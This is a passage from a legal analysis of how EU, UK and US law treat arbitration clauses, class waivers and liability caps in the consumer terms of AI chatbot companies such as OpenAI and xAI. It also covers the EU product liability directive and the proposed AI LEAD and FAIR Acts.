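Class waivers matter less in Europe because organizations usually bring group claims instead of users. Under the Representative Actions Directive (2020/1828), which has applied since June 2023, approved consumer associations can seek court orders and compensation for groups of consumers. The claim must involve a breach of an EU law listed in the directive, and the list includes laws on unfair terms, privacy, defective products and AI.

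The directive contains no express ban on class waivers. But a consumer association never accepted ChatGPT's terms, so a waiver in them can't stop it from suing. A company might try to use the waiver against individual users in countries where they have to sign up for the claim. Those users would argue that the waiver is an unfair term.

Public authorities can also act against unfair terms. In coordinated cross-border cases, member states must allow fines whose maximum is at least 4 percent of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. The risk of such a fine gives a company a reason to remove an unfair clause before anyone challenges it.

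### Defective software after 9 December 2026

The strongest European rule against liability caps is in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even if they took reasonable care. Article 15 forbids them to exclude or limit that liability by contract, so judges don't have to decide whether a cap is fair.

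The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product even if people use it online as a service, according to a passage of the preamble reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. American courts are still debating whether such software is a product. The preamble also treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU*. The rules apply to free products too, as long as the company supplies them commercially. They cover death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm and some losses of property and data.

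The same passage in the preamble excludes information, so product liability doesn't apply to the content of e-books and media files. OpenAI would argue that a wrong sentence about blood thinners is information too. It could cite a 2021 ruling by the Court of Justice about an Austrian newspaper. A reader was hurt after following advice in the newspaper's health column to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes. The court held that the advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

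A chatbot user could reasonably reply that the newspaper only carried a columnist's mistake, whereas ChatGPT's software produces the answer and can be defective because it does so unreliably. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction between design and content in *Garcia*. European courts will have to decide how far to apply that distinction.

ChatGPT has been on the market for years, so someone injured in January 2027 might also have to show that the version she used was new enough. This problem should soon disappear because companies release new models so often.

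If her claim falls outside the directive, she can still sue under national law for negligence or breach of contract. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive meant to make claims over carelessly built AI easier to prove, according to LexisNexis' *EU product liability for AI and software* (2025).

### The United Kingdom

In Britain, section 65 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevents a business from using its terms to exclude or restrict liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. If the woman with the hospital bill lived in Manchester and proved that the company had been negligent, the cap would not reduce her damages. For other losses, a court asks whether the term is fair.

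Section 91 of the Arbitration Act 1996 makes an arbitration clause automatically unfair to a consumer who claims no more than a fixed sum, currently £5,000. That covers nearly every billing dispute. For a larger claim, a judge has to decide whether the clause is fair.

In 2023 the High Court in London refused to enforce an arbitration award that Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, had won against a British customer who had lost more than £600,000. Kraken's terms sent disputes to arbitration by JAMS in San Francisco, and the judge refused partly because that clause was unfair to a consumer. An American company can therefore win an arbitration in California under its own terms and still be unable to enforce the award in the customer's home country.

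### What OpenAI and SpaceXSI offer Europeans

Both companies set different terms for people in the EU, the UK and a few neighboring countries. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Europe Terms of Use*, and SpaceXSI adds a European section to its general terms.

| | OpenAI, US | OpenAI, Europe | SpaceXSI, US | SpaceXSI, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where disputes go | Arbitration | User's local courts | Courts in two Texas counties | Irish courts, as far as the law permits |
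| Governing law | California | Where the user lives | Texas | Irish, plus mandatory protections from the user's country |
| Class waiver | Yes | None | Yes | In the general terms, "where permitted" |
| Quality | "As is" | "Reasonable skill and care" | "As is" | Refers to consumers' legal guarantee |
| Cap for consumers | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None | Amount paid or $100, whichever is greater | No figure in the European section |

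In Europe, OpenAI disclaims responsibility for a loss only if it acted with professional diligence, didn't break the terms and could not reasonably have foreseen the loss when the user joined. A dangerous answer about medication is easy to foresee, so the clause would hardly help the company. SpaceXSI's European liability clause is nearly identical. Its European terms also omit the indemnity that American users owe.

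OpenAI also promises Europeans that changes to its terms will apply only "going forward". That promise is close to the wording that would protect its American arbitration clause from the argument in *Carey*.

SpaceXSI gives up less, because its terms require a consumer in Madrid to sue in Ireland but let the company sue her in Spain. EU jurisdiction rules would probably let her sue at home anyway, and the words "to the extent permitted by law" allow for that. But she might never find out, because those words are immediately followed by a statement that disputes "must proceed exclusively" in Ireland.

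These concessions apply only to consumers. If a European uses ChatGPT for work, OpenAI's $100 cap applies and the San Francisco courts have exclusive jurisdiction, so the designer who lost a client would be no better off in Berlin than in Toronto.

Canadians get the American terms, even in provinces that prohibit parts of them. OpenAI's European terms don't cover Canada. Similarly, X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 9 October users outside the EU, the UK and a few neighboring countries would have to use Texas courts, with arbitration as a fallback. A Quebecer who reads that arbitration is mandatory may believe it and give up. Voiding the clause doesn't prevent this, which is why the new Ontario Act forbids companies to include it.

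### Why Congress can do what states can't

Congress can make exceptions to the FAA, but states can't, because the FAA displaces state laws against arbitration, even for serious injuries. In 2012 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a West Virginia rule against enforcing arbitration clauses in lawsuits over injuries and deaths in nursing homes. A state law that voided arbitration clauses for chatbot injuries would almost certainly fail for the same reason.

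States have more power over terms that don't involve arbitration. They can restrict liability caps, disclaimers, and the class waivers that apply in court. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, for example, gives consumers a right to bring class actions and voids any waiver of that right. A Californian could use the Act against Grok's class waiver as long as her case stayed in court, but not against ChatGPT's waiver while OpenAI's arbitration clause was in force.

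Congress has passed one broad exception to the FAA in recent years, and two bills would go further.

| | 2022 Act on sexual harassment and assault | FAIR Act | AI LEAD Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes covered | Sexual harassment and assault | Consumer, employment, antitrust and civil rights | Harm from AI systems |
| Arbitration clause | Void if the claimant chooses | Void | Probably unenforceable |
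| Class waiver | Void if the claimant chooses | Void | Probably unenforceable |
| Forum clause | Unaffected | Unaffected | Probably unenforceable |
| Liability cap | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unenforceable if unreasonable |
| Status | In force | Passed the House in 2019 and 2022, but not the Senate | Introduced in September 2025 |

### Sexualized chatbots and deepfakes

Under the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act, enacted in 2022, a person who alleges sexual assault or harassment can reject an arbitration clause or class waiver that she accepted before the dispute. A court decides whether the law applies, even if the contract gives such questions to an arbitrator.

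Congress was thinking mainly of employees, but the text isn't limited to them. The part on sexual assault requires physical contact, so it doesn't cover words or images. The part on harassment covers conduct "alleged to constitute sexual harassment" under federal, tribal or state law, so a chatbot user needs a harassment law that applies to their case. California has one for business and professional relationships, such as those with doctors, landlords and teachers, and it covers unwelcome "verbal" and "visual" conduct of a sexual nature.

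If a companion chatbot sends sexual messages to a 14-year-old, her parents could argue that the company has a service relationship with her and is responsible for what its product sends. The company would reply that only a person can harass someone, and a program isn't a person. It might add that the girl started the conversation, although that argument is weak when the user is a child.

The people suing xAI over sexualized images face a different problem, because the person who asked Grok for an image looks more like the harasser than the company does. In the plaintiffs' favor, the Act covers any case that "relates to" a harassment dispute, and several courts have let a plaintiff keep all her claims in court if one of them is for harassment. No court appears to have applied the Act to a chatbot or a deepfake.

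The Act doesn't cover forum clauses, so even if it applied, the clause in dispute could still send the case to Texas. The Act would, however, remove Grok's class waiver and fallback arbitration clause.

### The AI LEAD Act and the FAIR Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Section 201 would make unenforceable any language in a company's terms that "waives any right, proscribes any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability" for harm covered by the bill. These limits are labeled "unconscionable" in the section's heading, but a user wouldn't have to prove unconscionability and could also sue a company just for including the language.

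The bill seems to cover both OpenAI's arbitration clause, which rules out a court, and its class waiver, which rules out a procedure. But it mentions neither arbitration nor the Federal Arbitration Act, and the U.S. Supreme Court expects Congress to be clear when it overrides that statute. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), customers relied on a federal law that referred to "a right to sue" and voided any waiver of their rights, but the Court still sent them to arbitration. Section 201 is more explicit because it refers to forums, but its drafters could avoid years of litigation by adding the word "arbitration".

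The rule on caps is also open to dispute. A limit of $240 on an $80,000 injury would be hard to call reasonable. But the bill also covers financial loss, and a court might accept a cap for the subscriber who trusted a spreadsheet formula in a $5 million deal. The bill wouldn't apply to the $20 overcharge, because it defines harm as an effect of using the AI system.

The FAIR Act (Forced Arbitration Injustice Repeal Act), by contrast, would void arbitration clauses and class waivers in consumer disputes generally, including those over digital services, but leave the $100 cap in place. The overcharged subscribers could then sue together. An injured user would benefit most if both bills passed.

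Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the FAIR Act seems close to becoming law. In August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed that bill as only introduced. Supporters have reintroduced the FAIR Act since 2022, but the Senate has not passed it. No AI statute that Congress has passed appears to void these terms.

### Objections to bans

A ban removes good clauses along with bad ones. Niantic offered to pay the fees for most claims and to cover the legal costs of players who won, which is better than what many people get in court. Section 7 of the Ontario Act treats that clause the same as one like Uber's, which required US$14,500 in up-front fees. People in Ontario can still agree to arbitrate after a dispute begins, but by then one side usually expects to do better in court and refuses.

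The AI LEAD Act would also cover lawsuits filed after it passed, even if the injury came earlier. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this raises concerns about fairness and due process. The warning is convincing for the bill's new liability without fault, since a company can't go back and redesign a product it has already released. It is weaker for a ban on arbitration clauses, which changes who hears the claim. Liability caps fall in between, because a company may have set its prices with them in mind.

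Companies also argue that without these terms they would have to charge more or withdraw products. Their own contracts are evidence against the stronger claim, that they would have to withdraw products. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to consumers across Europe without an arbitration clause, class waiver or liability cap, and Anthropic and Google don't use arbitration clauses in their US consumer terms.

But the European comparison has a weakness, because giving up a $100 cap costs OpenAI much less in Germany than in California, where one jury could award a family millions. In Europe, juries don't normally decide injury claims, awards tend to be smaller, and the loser often pays the winner's lawyers.
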